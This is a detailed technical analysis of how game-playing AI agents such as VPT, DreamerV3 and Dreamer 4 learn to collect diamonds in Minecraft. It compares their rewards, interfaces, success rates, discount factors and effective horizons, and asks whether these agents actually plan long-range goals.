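Hafner and colleagues built their task on MineRL, the research platform used for a series of diamond competitions. An attempt lasts 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, unless the agent dies first. The researchers also fixed faults they found by playing the game themselves. In the original platform, for example, an attempt ended as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. The diamond often hadn't reached the agent's inventory by then, so many successful attempts earned no reward for it.

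DreamerV3 receives an image of only 64 by 64 pixels, a quarter as many as VPT, but it doesn't have to read its inventory from the screen. Separate inputs give it the exact count of each of more than 400 items, the item in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath. VPT might fail a test because it didn't detect that its pickaxe was gone, but DreamerV3 would receive a pickaxe count of zero.

Another input records the largest number of each item that the agent has held at once since the attempt began. Hafner and colleagues include it to show the agent which milestones it has already reached, since each one earns a reward only once. The agent therefore doesn't have to remember how far it has progressed through the technology tree. One way to test whether a policy relies on this record or on the current item count is to see what the agent does after losing its iron pickaxe. The current count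 would fall to zero, but the record would still be one. A policy that relies on the record would keep digging for diamonds, whereas one that relies on the current count could make another pickaxe.

At each step the agent picks one of 25 actions, which cover movement, turning the camera, using the mouse buttons, and crafting or equipping particular items. DreamerV3 crafts an item with one action if it has what the recipe requires, whereas VPT had to open a menu and drag materials into the right squares.

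Hafner and colleagues also sped up mining so that blocks break within a few steps. They calculate that at normal speed, a policy choosing at random among 25 actions would hold down the mouse button for 400 steps in a row, their figure for breaking a block of wood, with probability (1/25)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. A log actually takes about 60 steps, but the chance of breaking one is still only about 1 in 10⁸⁴. If a block took three steps, a random policy would succeed about once in 25³, or 15,625, tries, which is often enough to learn from.

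The DreamerV3 paper argues that learning to hold a button for hundreds of steps isn't what makes Minecraft interesting. That is fair if the question is whether an agent can order its subgoals, since holding a button isn't a subgoal. The crafting actions simplify the task in a more important way. An agent that has planks and sticks and is standing by a crafting table is one action away from a wooden pickaxe, and a random policy would choose that action about once every 25 steps. The agent can therefore make the next item by chance, without any idea of what the item is for. This is probably why an entropy bonus was enough for DreamerV3, while VPT needed human habits to guide its exploration.

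### What "from scratch" means

Hafner and colleagues describe DreamerV3 as the first algorithm, to their knowledge, to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula". The agent never learned from human play, and the researchers did not use an adaptive curriculum, which changes the tasks a learner practises as it improves. Every attempt began with an empty inventory and had the same rewards.

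But people wrote the list of rewards. In each attempt, the agent earns 1 point the first time it obtains each of 12 items: the wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, the eight things needed to make them (logs, planks, sticks, a crafting table, cobblestone, iron ore, a furnace and iron ingots), and the diamond. The MineRL competitions used the same milestones but gave more points for the valuable ones. DreamerV3 also loses 0.01 points for each heart of health lost and gains 0.01 for each restored. The researchers did not check whether this health reward helped.

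Like VPT's list, this one covers most of the technology tree. "From scratch" therefore applies only to the agent's skills, because people who knew how to get a diamond chose the intermediate items.

These rewards can still reasonably be called sparse. An attempt can last 36,000 steps, or half an hour, and contains at most 12 milestone rewards, so even a perfect full-length attempt would average one every 3,000 steps. DreamerV3 also earns each reward only once. VPT earned a fraction of a point for each of the 11 cobblestones it needed, while DreamerV3 earns a point for the first and nothing for the rest. Its second and third iron ingots also earn nothing, and their only use on the way to the diamond is to make the pickaxe.

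This is better evidence than anything in VPT's training that rewarding an agent for a later item can teach it to gather the materials. During training, the extra ingots must have gained their value from the later rewards they led to. The finished policy may still be a learned routine, though. An agent that kept smelting until the action for crafting an iron pickaxe worked would collect exactly the right number of ingots without representing why three are needed.

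Hafner and colleagues don't report a run in which only the diamond earned a reward, so it is hard to say how much the milestones contribute. The closest comparison, in *ARM-FM* (2025), uses a different algorithm and a different game. An agent had to gather wood, stone, iron and diamond in that order in Craftium, an open-source platform inspired by Minecraft. When only the diamond earned a reward, an agent trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, made negligible progress. With added rewards for intermediate stages, generated automatically by an AI model, PPO consistently learned the whole sequence. DreamerV3 learns more from the same play than PPO does, so it might manage with fewer milestones. But it has the same basic difficulty, because neither its critic nor its world model can learn the value of a diamond if the agent never finds one.

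### Ten successful runs and a 0.4% success rate

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in ten runs of 100 million steps each, and the agent found at least one diamond in every run. Yet by the end of training, the agents were finding diamonds in only 0.4% of attempts.

Both figures are correct because one counts runs and the other counts attempts. A run of 100 million steps contains at least 2,700 attempts, and more if the agent often dies early. The run counts as a success if any attempt yields a diamond. If an agent made 1,000 attempts at the final rate, it would find at least one diamond with probability 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. The success of all ten runs therefore shows that the training method reliably gets as far as a first diamond, but not that a trained agent is likely to find one when placed in a new world.

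The average returns better reflect a typical attempt. DreamerV3 scored 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO, three RL algorithms that learn without a world model. Since each milestone is worth 1 point and the health rewards are tiny, DreamerV3 reached about nine of the 12 milestones on average. The ninth is usually the furnace, or the iron ore if the agent builds its furnace first. Some agents trained with the other algorithms made an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

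All four algorithms had the same rewards, inputs and actions, so the milestone list alone can't explain DreamerV3's lead, and how an algorithm learns from its experience must also matter. The algorithms had equal amounts of play but not equal amounts of computing. Hafner and colleagues note that PPO runs about ten times as fast as Dreamer, because Dreamer trains on each piece of experience many more times.

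The journal version, published in April 2025, reports the same main result, with Dreamer collecting diamonds in all ten runs of 100 million steps. It adds "to our knowledge" to the claim to be first. The 0.4% figure and the returns above come from the 2024 revision of the preprint.

Accounts differ on how long the agent took to find its first diamond. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, the web page by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues that accompanies their paper, shows a first diamond after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play, which is consistent with 20 steps a second. Scientific American (2025) cites Hafner for a figure of about nine days of continuous play. A complete training run also takes nine days on one graphics processor, so the article may have confused computing time with playing time. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes, but unlike the agent, they start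 out able to recognize basic objects such as trees.

The web page also has uncut videos of successful attempts, in which the agent searches for trees, swims across lakes and crosses mountains. They show that the policy can handle many kinds of terrain and doesn't need to start next to a tree. However, these successes were selected, and simply wandering until a tree comes into view would produce much of the same behaviour.

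### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) instead tried to train an agent to get a diamond without any practice in the game. Their motivation was robotics, where letting a half-trained robot learn by trial and error can be slow and unsafe. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from 2,541 hours of play that freelancers had recorded for the VPT project. The recordings included key presses, mouse movements and a log of events such as crafting a pickaxe.

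"Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models" says that Dreamer used 100 times less data than VPT. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues found online. VPT's policy trained on only the roughly 70,000 hours that remained after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28.

Training had three phases. In the first, a world model learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The model has 2 billion parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 200 million, and has to predict detailed 360-by-640-pixel images, including the crafting menus. In the second phase, the researchers added a policy and a reward predictor and trained both on 20 tasks identified from the event log, such as mining logs, crafting a furnace and using a stone pickaxe. An extra input indicates the current task, and the policy learned by behavioural cloning to predict what a player doing that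 task would do. The reward predictor learned to recognise when the task was complete.

The third phase was RL in imagination. The world model started from moments in the recordings and generated what would happen next as the policy acted. The reward predictor scored the results, and a critic estimated reward beyond the end of each generated sequence, much as in DreamerV3. A KL penalty kept the policy near the cloned one. It was largest when the agent often did something that the human players almost never did, which kept the agent within what Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap call "the space of reasonable behaviors". VPT's KL penalty ran in the opposite direction and protected skills that the agent might need later.

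These phases trained the agent on 20 separate tasks, not on the diamond task as a whole. At test time, the researchers joined the tasks with a fixed list of prompts.

### The prompt list

The list has 25 entries, each giving one of the trained tasks and how many times to do it. It starts with collecting 10 logs, then making 20 planks and a crafting table, placing the table, making four sticks and a wooden pickaxe, and using the pickaxe. It continues through stone and iron and ends with collecting diamonds, with no limit on the number.

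Because of the list, the agent never has to work out that a diamond requires iron or that iron requires stone. It also doesn't have to decide whether to go back for its crafting table, which VPT had to learn to do. Dreamer 4's list includes crafting and placing a new table three times, before the wooden pickaxe, the stone pickaxe and the furnace. The researchers expected the agent to have moved away from the old table, so they included these steps in the prompts.

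Four of the trained tasks don't appear in the list: mining coal, placing a furnace, opening a furnace and opening a crafting table. When prompted for three iron ingots, the agent therefore has to place the furnace, open it and load it with ore and fuel without a separate prompt for each step. This is real sequencing, but the sequence is short and players repeat it in the same way many times in the recordings.

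The prompts also make up for the network's short context of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. An agent that has been tunnelling for five minutes may have no other record of what it was looking for. In DreamerV3, the input that records past items serves a similar purpose.

Dreamer 4 moves through the list in only one direction. If it loses its iron pickaxe while looking for diamonds, the prompt stays set to diamonds instead of returning to the pickaxe task. A user also cannot request something new, such as a bucket, because the task input is a set of 20 switches, one for each trained task.

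### Dreamer 4's results

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested each agent in 1,000 attempts of 60 minutes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced each item.

| Agent | Log | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloning only | 84.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
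| Cloning from scratch, with prompts | 97.3 | 86.5 | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3, with prompts | 98.5 | 94.1 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| World model and cloning, no prompts | 92.6 | 77.3 | 38.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| World model and cloning, with prompts | 99.6 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 99.1 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The VPT row is for the early-game model before any RL, so it doesn't show that Dreamer 4 beats the VPT agent that crafted diamond pickaxes. The Gemma 3 agent started as a Google model pretrained on a vast amount of text and images, which the researchers then trained on the recordings by cloning. It did better than the agent trained by cloning from scratch but worse than the one trained by cloning on top of the Minecraft world model. For this task, learning to predict Minecraft video was more useful preparation than general knowledge.

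The two rows for the world model and cloning show the prompts' effect most clearly. Adding a task input raised the policy's success rate from 0.1% to 16.9% for the iron pickaxe and from 38.4% to 89.4% for the stone pickaxe. Some of this gain may come from training, since a policy given the player's task can predict the player's actions more easily. Still, the task input made little difference to getting logs and a large difference to getting iron tools, as expected if the agent's main trouble was deciding what to do next. Even without prompts, the agent made a stone pickaxe in more than a third of attempts, so it learned a fair amount about the order of steps from the recordings alone.

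RL in imagination then raised the iron pickaxe rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and produced the only diamonds, in seven of 1,000 attempts. The diamond result is unlikely to be luck. If the two agents had the same true rate, the chance that all seven successes would go to Dreamer 4 is 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128. RL also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful attempts from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

Most of the remaining difficulty is finding the diamond. Only about one in 40 of Dreamer 4's attempts that produced an iron pickaxe went on to obtain a diamond, compared with about one in four for the RL-trained VPT. Dreamer 4 usually had plenty of time left, since it made the pickaxe about 13 minutes into a 60-minute attempt. But the recordings contain far fewer examples of finding diamonds than of chopping wood, and a 9.6-second memory is a handicap when exploring tunnels. VPT's agent also practised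 in the real game, over more than a million attempts. The list of prompts doesn't help with this last stage, because the final prompt names the target without breaking the search into smaller steps.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap conclude that getting a diamond demonstrates "successful long-horizon strategies". The whole system carries out a long strategy, but its long-range part is in the prompt list. They name "automatically discovering goals to break up long tasks" as future work, acknowledging that Dreamer 4 doesn't yet do this.

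### Diamond results since Dreamer 4

More recent projects often use a language model to choose subgoals. Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, trained a controller based on DreamerV3 to follow written instructions, then had a vision-language model watch the game and write them. On the diamond task, the controller scored 8.2 by itself and 11.7 with GPT-4o writing the instructions. GPT-4o scored 10.4 when it chose the actions directly. These scores measure progress towards the diamond, but they can't be counts of DreamerV3's milestones, since one agent scored 12.3, above that scale's maximum. They also don't show how often each agent got a diamond.

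In one control experiment, Tang and colleagues trained the controller with random strings instead of meaningful instructions. It scored 8.3, about the same as with no instructions, so the extra input helped only when it carried information about what to do. As in Dreamer 4, a controller that already plays fairly well gets further when something else picks its next subgoal. Here the planner, unlike a fixed list, can at least observe the game and change its instructions.

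Agents driven by language models have since progressed well beyond collecting diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that a group of agents using a Google model completed the game, which normally means killing a monster called the Ender Dragon. *EviCraft* (2026) tested six models in 600 survival runs with 22 milestones, of which the diamond is the eleventh. These agents start with extensive knowledge of Minecraft from text, including its recipes, so their success is weak evidence about whether a policy trained by reward or imitation learns to choose its own subgoals.

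### The three systems compared

The success rates of VPT, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 are not directly comparable. The time limit was 10 minutes for VPT, 30 for DreamerV3 and 60 for Dreamer 4. DreamerV3 had quick mining and one-step crafting, while the other two had to use the mouse and menus. Dreamer 4 had prompts but no practice in the game. VPT collected diamonds at a much higher rate than DreamerV3, but after about 1.4 million attempts, compared with a few thousand in each DreamerV3 run.

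| | VPT after RL | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | About 70,000 hours of online video, labelled with the help of 1,962 hours of recorded play; then 1.4 million attempts in the game | About 1,400 hours of its own play per run; no human play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play; no practice in the game |
| What the agent receives | Picture of 128 × 128 pixels | Picture of 64 × 64 pixels, exact inventory, record of items obtained, health | Picture of 360 × 640 pixels, current task |
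| Controls | Keyboard and mouse, ordinary mining and menus | 25 actions, one-step crafting, quick mining | Keyboard and mouse, ordinary mining and menus |
| Reward | Weighted points for 15 items, with quantities | 1 point for each of 12 items, once per attempt; small health rewards | Predicted completion of each of 20 tasks, in imagined play |
| Main sources of subgoal order | Reward list, human videos, game rules | Reward list, game rules | Fixed prompt list, human recordings, game rules |
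| Time limit | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% of attempts | Not the headline measure; average return of 9.1 out of 12 | 29% of attempts |
| Diamond | Almost 20% of attempts | 0.4% of attempts at the end of training; at least one in all ten runs | 0.7% of attempts |

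## Analysis: how far ahead the diamond task requires an agent to look

Descriptions of the diamond task often give its length in actions. The Dreamer 4 paper by Hafner and colleagues states that it "requires choosing sequences of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions", and InfoQ (2025), a news site for software developers, repeated the figure. Baker and colleagues give 24,000 actions for a diamond pickaxe. None of these sources claims that an agent plans that many steps ahead, but readers can easily take the figures that way.

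### What the action count measures

The figure of 24,000 actions equals 20 minutes of play at 20 actions a second, and it is a lower bound for people. VPT's attempts ended after 12,000 actions, so every diamond pickaxe it crafted took at most half of the 24,000.

Many of these actions involve no decision. Baker and colleagues found that the most common action people take, at 35% of the total, is to press no key and leave the mouse still. Breaking a log takes 60 attack actions, which a random policy completes about once in 2⁶⁰ tries, but a person makes only one decision, to hold the button down.

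Crafting inflates the count in the same way. *GROOT* divides the making of a crafting table into four parts: opening the inventory, clicking the recipe button, clicking the table and dragging it into the inventory. With VPT's controls, each part can take several actions because the agent has to move the cursor across the screen. DreamerV3 makes the table with a single action.

Other systems plan in much larger units. *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (2023) describes Plan4MC, whose planner arranges learned skills such as finding a sheep. *StructAgent* (2026) uses a language model to divide Minecraft tasks into subtasks for other networks to carry out.

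| System | What counts as one step | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | The state of the keyboard and mouse, 20 times a second | Over 24,000 for a diamond pickaxe, at human speed |
| Plan4MC | One learned skill | 117 in the initial plan for an iron pickaxe |
| Dreamer 4 | One prompted task, repeated as required | 25 for a diamond |
| StructAgent | One subtask | About 11 for an iron item |

These end points differ, but not by enough to explain a range from 11 to 24,000. The count can fall even further when an agent writes programs, as Voyager does using a language model. Hafner and colleagues point out that Voyager relies on a scripting layer with high-level actions built for the game. One decision can therefore cover a whole stretch of gathering. Action counts don't measure foresight, since doubling the game's control rate would double the count for an agent that played exactly as before.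 The same caution applies to longer tasks, such as the Gemini agents' defeat of the Ender Dragon.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, partly as a test of long-term reasoning. According to *CrafterDojo* (2025), reaching a diamond takes a similar number of prerequisite items in both games, but the estimated running time is 7.8 seconds in Crafter and about 11 minutes in Minecraft. Some of that difference comes from the speed of the software, but Crafter still poses much the same problem of ordering subgoals in a far shorter game.

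### Discount factors

The discount factor used in training, γ, gives another measure of how far ahead an agent looks. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value. A common summary is 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps at which a reward keeps about 37% of its value. VPT's discount factor of 0.999 gives 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 both use 0.997, which gives 333 steps, or about 17 seconds.

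| Delay before the reward | Weight in VPT's training | Weight in Dreamer's training |
|---|---|---|
| 333 steps (17 seconds) | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 steps (50 seconds) | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 steps (8.3 minutes) | 0.000045 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 24,000 steps (20 minutes) | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻³² |

As the last row shows, at the start of a 24,000-step game, the diamond pickaxe at the end has practically no weight in either system's training. This is the row that matters for the common claim.

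The third row covers the longest single gap, from the iron pickaxe to the first diamond. (DreamerV3 digs faster than people do, so its gap may be shorter.) Under VPT's training objective, a diamond that far away is worth almost nothing compared with small, immediate rewards. A diamond (8/3 points) more than about 3.3 minutes away is worth less than a plank now (1/20 of a point).

However, the table assumes that the delay is fixed, and the time it takes to find a diamond depends heavily on luck. Suppose that each step of the search has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning one up, so that the search takes 10,000 steps on average. With p for that chance, the average weight of the reward is

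pγ / [1 − γ(1 − p)]

which comes to about 0.09 for VPT and 0.03 for Dreamer. These are small but usable weights. In VPT's case, 96% of the total comes from the quarter or so of searches that succeed within 3,000 steps, or two and a half minutes. Real searches are less favourable, because the agent first has to dig down to where the diamonds are. But the calculation shows how a short-sighted learner can get better at a long search. It learns from the lucky, quick finds, and whatever made those work, such as digging at the right depth, also helps when the search drags on.

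### Milestone rewards and shorter problems

Milestone rewards break the rest of the chain into pieces that fit these scales much better. In Baker and colleagues' timings of human players, the largest gap on the way to stone tools is the 1,400 actions after the first wooden tools. VPT's discounting leaves a reward at that distance with a quarter of its weight, and the agent also earns points for cobblestone within that gap.

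Dreamer 4's average times are spaced similarly. Most milestones came 0.5 to 1.5 minutes after the previous one. The longest gap before the iron pickaxe was the 3.2 minutes between the stone pickaxe and the first iron ore. The diamond came 7.4 minutes after the iron pickaxe. These gaps are approximate because each average covers only the attempts that reached that item.

So an agent can move along the technology tree even if it is trained to consider rewards only a minute or so ahead. The reward for an ingot is close once the agent has iron ore, as is the reward for a pickaxe once it has ingots. DreamerV3 gets no reward for its second and third ingots, but it makes them shortly before it is rewarded for the pickaxe that requires them.

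The same arithmetic applies to VPT's habit of returning to its crafting table, one of the better signs of flexibility in its play. The table lets the agent make a stone pickaxe, which earns a full point about 1,400 actions later, or about 0.25 after discounting. The first cobblestone is worth 0.09, so going back for the table would be worthwhile even if it meant losing the cobblestone reward altogether. Learning to keep the table therefore requires looking about 70 seconds ahead and doesn't depend on the reward for the diamond.

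DreamerV3's entropy bonus, which has a coefficient of 0.0003, gives a rough idea of how far ahead a reward can directly influence its actions. When a policy balances reward against a bonus of that size, an advantage of 0.0003 points makes the better of two actions about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a much smaller advantage leaves them almost equally likely. Discounting shrinks a one-point reward to 0.0003 after about 2,700 steps, or two and a quarter minutes. This estimate is generous because it assumes that a single action decides whether the agent gets the reward.

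When rewards are that distant, VPT's KL penalty pulls the agent towards human habits instead. Baker and colleagues saw the finished agent use efficient mining patterns and explore caves. Some of its persistence during the long search may come from the people in the videos, who were deliberately looking for diamonds.

Scientific American reports that DreamerV3 uses its world model to simulate future scenarios and guide its decisions, but it does so only in training, so the model does not help the agent look further ahead during play.

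### Whether a discount limits the trained policy

One could object that a discount factor is part of the training objective and doesn't limit what a policy can represent or how long its behaviour stays coherent.

Discounting favors the faster of two routes to the same reward. If a diamond were the only reward, then under VPT's discounting, reaching it after 9,000 steps would be worth 2.7 times as much as reaching it after 10,000, and a perfect learner would take the faster route however small both values were. In practice, training is noisy and its objective includes other terms, so very small differences get lost.

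More importantly, behavioural cloning has no discount factor. A player who gathers extra wood in the first minute may be preparing for something 20 minutes away, and a policy trained to predict this player's actions can learn to prepare in the same way. VPT began as such a policy, so it may have learned long-range structure before the later training that used a discount. VPT is less likely to be following a plan it remembers, because its memory is short. During RL it processed play in stretches of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, with some information carried over from earlier stretches. But it doesn't have to remember everything, because the inventory, the tunnel and the tools in view show what it has done so far.

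A learned routine can stay coherent for hours without any long-range goal, so we can't tell from VPT's discount factor or from 24,000 orderly actions whether it has a distant goal. A better test would be whether an agent gives up a reward it could get soon for a benefit many minutes away, when neither its training rewards nor human example favours that choice. Baker and colleagues report no such test.

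### The effective horizon

The discount scale depends on a number the designers choose. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) propose a measure that depends instead on the task, its rewards and the policy that explores it. They wanted to explain why RL often works with random exploration, even though learning this way should take impossibly long in the worst case.

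Their measure comes from a simple search algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy. At the first step of the task, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of k actions. After each sequence it plays at random until the attempt ends, repeats this m times and averages the total reward. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, then does the same for the second step, and so on. If there are A possible actions and T steps in an attempt, all this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of play, which equals T² × Aᴴ with

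H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The first term, k, is the number of steps ahead the algorithm has to search exhaustively. The second term converts the number of random trials into steps of search depth, since multiplying the trials by A increases the work as much as searching one step deeper.

A toy version of crafting illustrates this. It has four actions (chop, make planks, make a table and make a pickaxe), each of which works only after the one before it, and an attempt lasts exactly four steps. If only the pickaxe is rewarded, an agent that chops first and then acts at random succeeds on average once in 4³, or 64, tries, while an agent that starts with any other action cannot succeed. The algorithm needs 48 trials per action to have an even chance of getting the whole sequence right,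 if a tie counts as a failure. The table shows the results for this case and three variations, all with k = 1.

| Reward | How the agent plays after the tested action | Trials needed, m | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickaxe only | At random | 48 | 3.8 |
| One point for each of the four items | At random | 3 | 1.8 |
| Pickaxe only | Makes the right next move half the time | 7 | 2.4 |
| Pickaxe only | Makes the right next move 90% of the time | 1 | 1.0 |

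In the first row, the effective horizon is nearly the full four steps, and a larger k doesn't reduce it. Milestone rewards cut it by more than half because chopping now earns a reward regardless of what happens next. In the last two rows, the reward is as sparse as in the first, but the agent explores with a policy that already tends to choose sensible actions, as an imitation-trained policy would. If that policy is good enough, the agent only needs to test each action once.

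Without discounting, the effective horizon would still be 1.8 if the designers awarded the milestone points only at the end of the attempt, because the totals would not change. Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar example, in which every correct action earns a point but all the points arrive at the end. Random play is still enough to identify the better actions, so the algorithm doesn't have to search all the way to the reward.

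They tested the idea on 155 short tasks from Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid, three standard sets of RL environments. In 104 of these, an agent could play optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if all its later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks and only 15 of the other 51. Training times estimated from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's actual training times, a higher correlation than estimates from earlier theories had. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the effective horizon is at most 10.2.

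They also gave PPO a pretrained starting policy in 82 of the tasks, either trained on human data or transferred from a similar task. The effective horizon predicted how much this would change the training time. VPT's results fit this well. For a policy that presses or releases a button at random, getting a single log has an effective horizon of about 60, and milestone rewards don't help until the agent gets one. If imitation raises the chance of keeping the button down to 99% at each step, the agent gets the log in 55% of tries. It can then learn from the milestone rewards, as it did when Baker and colleagues started RL from the early-game model.

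In the log example, holding down a button has an effective horizon of 60 because the action is hard to discover by chance, not because it requires connecting means to ends. The effective horizon describes the problem a learner faces, so a trained policy that has solved a problem with a long effective horizon may simply react to what it sees.

### The missing figure for Minecraft

Nobody appears to have calculated the effective horizon of the diamond task. Calculating it exactly requires a complete table of the game's states and what every action does in each. Laidlaw and colleagues built such tables for tasks of 10 to 200 steps, some with more than 100 million states, but they could not do so for full-length Atari games. Minecraft's randomly generated worlds are practically endless.

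Their original definition also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) removes that assumption. It replaces the number of trials with a term based on the gap in value between the best action and the next best, because a narrow gap takes more trials to detect. They tested this version on the same 155 tasks, none of which involved Minecraft, after changing them so that the game repeated the previous action 25% of the time.

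Running SQIRL, a learning algorithm from the 2023 follow-up, on DreamerV3's version of Minecraft might give an indirect estimate of how far ahead an agent must look. SQIRL explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and another standard algorithm solved, and none of those on which both failed. The experiment would measure how far SQIRL gets along the technology tree with and without the milestone rewards. If it made iron pickaxes with the rewards, a few steps of lookahead would be enough to learn that much of the chain. Failure would be harder to interpret, since SQIRL also fails on some tasks that other algorithms solve.

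### Which measures bear on goal pursuit

| Measure | Value for the diamond task | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | Over 24,000 at human speed | Control rate and interface |
| Human completion time | More than 20 minutes for a diamond pickaxe | Players' skill and luck |
| Dependent subgoals | 11 rewarded items before the diamond in DreamerV3's list | How finely one divides the task |
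| Longest unrewarded gap | Often over 10,000 human actions | The reward list |
| Discount scale | 17 to 50 seconds | The designers' choice of discount factor |
| Effective horizon | Unknown | Interface, rewards and starting policy |

The action count gives the least information about goals. Human completion time is better because it doesn't depend on how an interface divides the work, and it indicates how long an agent must keep going without getting stuck or dying. But people spend much of that time walking and digging. *StructAgent* allows 12,000 to 18,000 steps for tasks in which an iron item takes about 11 subtasks, or more than 1,000 steps per subtask.

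The number of dependent subgoals is more directly relevant to goal pursuit, because at each one an agent could choose its next step for the sake of a later one. The number is evidence only when the agent has to work out the order itself. Dreamer 4 completes a long list of subgoals, but its prompts supply the list. The longest unrewarded gap is useful for a similar reason, since the designers' rewards don't guide the agent there. In the diamond task, though, that gap contains one long search and few changes of subgoal. It mainly requires persistence, and a policy that digs whenever it is underground with an iron pickaxe would be persistent enough.

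The lengths of successful attempts also vary widely. Harvesting a log or killing a sheep can take a few seconds or several times as long, depending on what is nearby. 15% of Baker and colleagues' players found a diamond within 10 minutes, although the full task usually takes more than 20. An agent that succeeds across this range must at least respond to its surroundings, but a learned routine does that too. To tell whether the agent is looking ahead, one would have to know whether it takes longer because it is working around an obstacle or because it wandered until it happened to find what it needed.

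## Observation: what the VPT foundation model does with no assigned goal

Baker and colleagues ran the VPT foundation model, before any reinforcement learning, in 2,500 survival games. Each game lasted an hour, or 72,000 actions. The model received no reward or instructions, so any goal it pursued had to come from imitating the people in its training videos.

The model chopped trees, made planks and sticks, and occasionally made a crafting table. It picked flowers and made dye from them, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, killed zombies at night, and took rare items from chests in villages. It could swim and cross rough ground. It also climbed by pillar jumping, repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot.

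Each of these looks like part of a plan, because people usually build a pillar to escape a hole or monsters, and make dye to colour something. But the model seldom got far along the technology tree. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the paid human players made 5.44.

The human players often had no assigned goal either. For much of the project, their only instruction was to play survival mode "like you normally would". Some later had to start a new world every half hour, which would have added a few crafting tables to their total. Deaths may also have limited the model's progress, since it lost everything it was carrying each time it died.

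### Why imitation produces fragments

The video doesn't show why a player does something. Someone who cuts down a tree may want a pickaxe, a house or a clear view, and the next few seconds look the same in each case. Baker and colleagues point out that a model trained by behavioural cloning therefore has to infer the player's intent from past frames alone.

Differences in players' aims would not be a problem for a perfect imitator with a complete memory. If a quarter of players who have just collected logs go on to make a set of tools, such a model would start making tools in a quarter of its games and then continue, because its earlier actions would show which kind of player it was imitating.

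A model with a short memory loses the evidence of what it was doing earlier. Suppose making the tools takes four steps, and a quarter of people complete all four. A model that chooses afresh at each step, with a one in four chance of continuing, will finish in only (1/4)⁴, or one in 256, of its games. The real model should do better, since planks at the bottom of the screen are a clue to what it was doing. But the example shows how a model can copy every step at the right rate and still almost never complete the project.

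The training data probably made this worse. When Baker and colleagues cut out unsuitable footage, they kept clips as short as five seconds, so many clips may start in the middle of a project. Most of the footage also shows players past the opening minutes, and a player who already has a stone pickaxe has less reason to make a crafting table. When the model started a game with an empty inventory, it was in a situation its videos seldom showed.

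### Removing the idle frames

Early cloned models were often idle for more than 95% of their actions, compared with 35% for people. A likely reason is that people start moving again for reasons that aren't visible on screen. Baker and colleagues give the example of players who stop to get a glass of water. When the picture has been still for a while, the safest prediction is that the player will do nothing in the next frame. A model that acts on this prediction keeps the picture still, which leads it to predict inaction again.

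The researchers fixed the problem by deleting idle frames from the training data. They tried deleting all of them, only runs of three or more, and only runs of 21 or more. Filtering generally raised crafting rates, and deleting runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two. They discovered this after training their largest models on data with all idle frames removed.

The model's constant activity is weak evidence of a goal, because the researchers filtered examples of people doing nothing out of the training data. This also removed examples of useful waiting, such as standing by a furnace until it finishes.

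A related problem arose when early versions predicted each key separately. Baker and colleagues describe a case where half the players move forward and attack, while half move left and drop an item. Such a model can only give each of the four keys a probability of one half, so it matches one of the two groups one time in eight, and one time in 16 it presses nothing, which no player did. The researchers mostly solved this by having the model choose among whole combinations of keys. That keeps simultaneous key presses consistent, but it doesn't make the model stick to one player's aim from minute to minute.

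### What further imitation brought out

Baker and colleagues then continued training the foundation model by behavioral cloning on two narrower sets of play. One was the early-game videos, and the other was about 420 hours of recordings in which the paid players had ten minutes to build a basic house and often began by making wooden and stone tools. The table shows how much training on each set multiplied the foundation model's rates.

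| | After early-game videos | After house-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 times | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |
| New steps in the technology tree | None | Wooden tools, cobblestone, stone tools |

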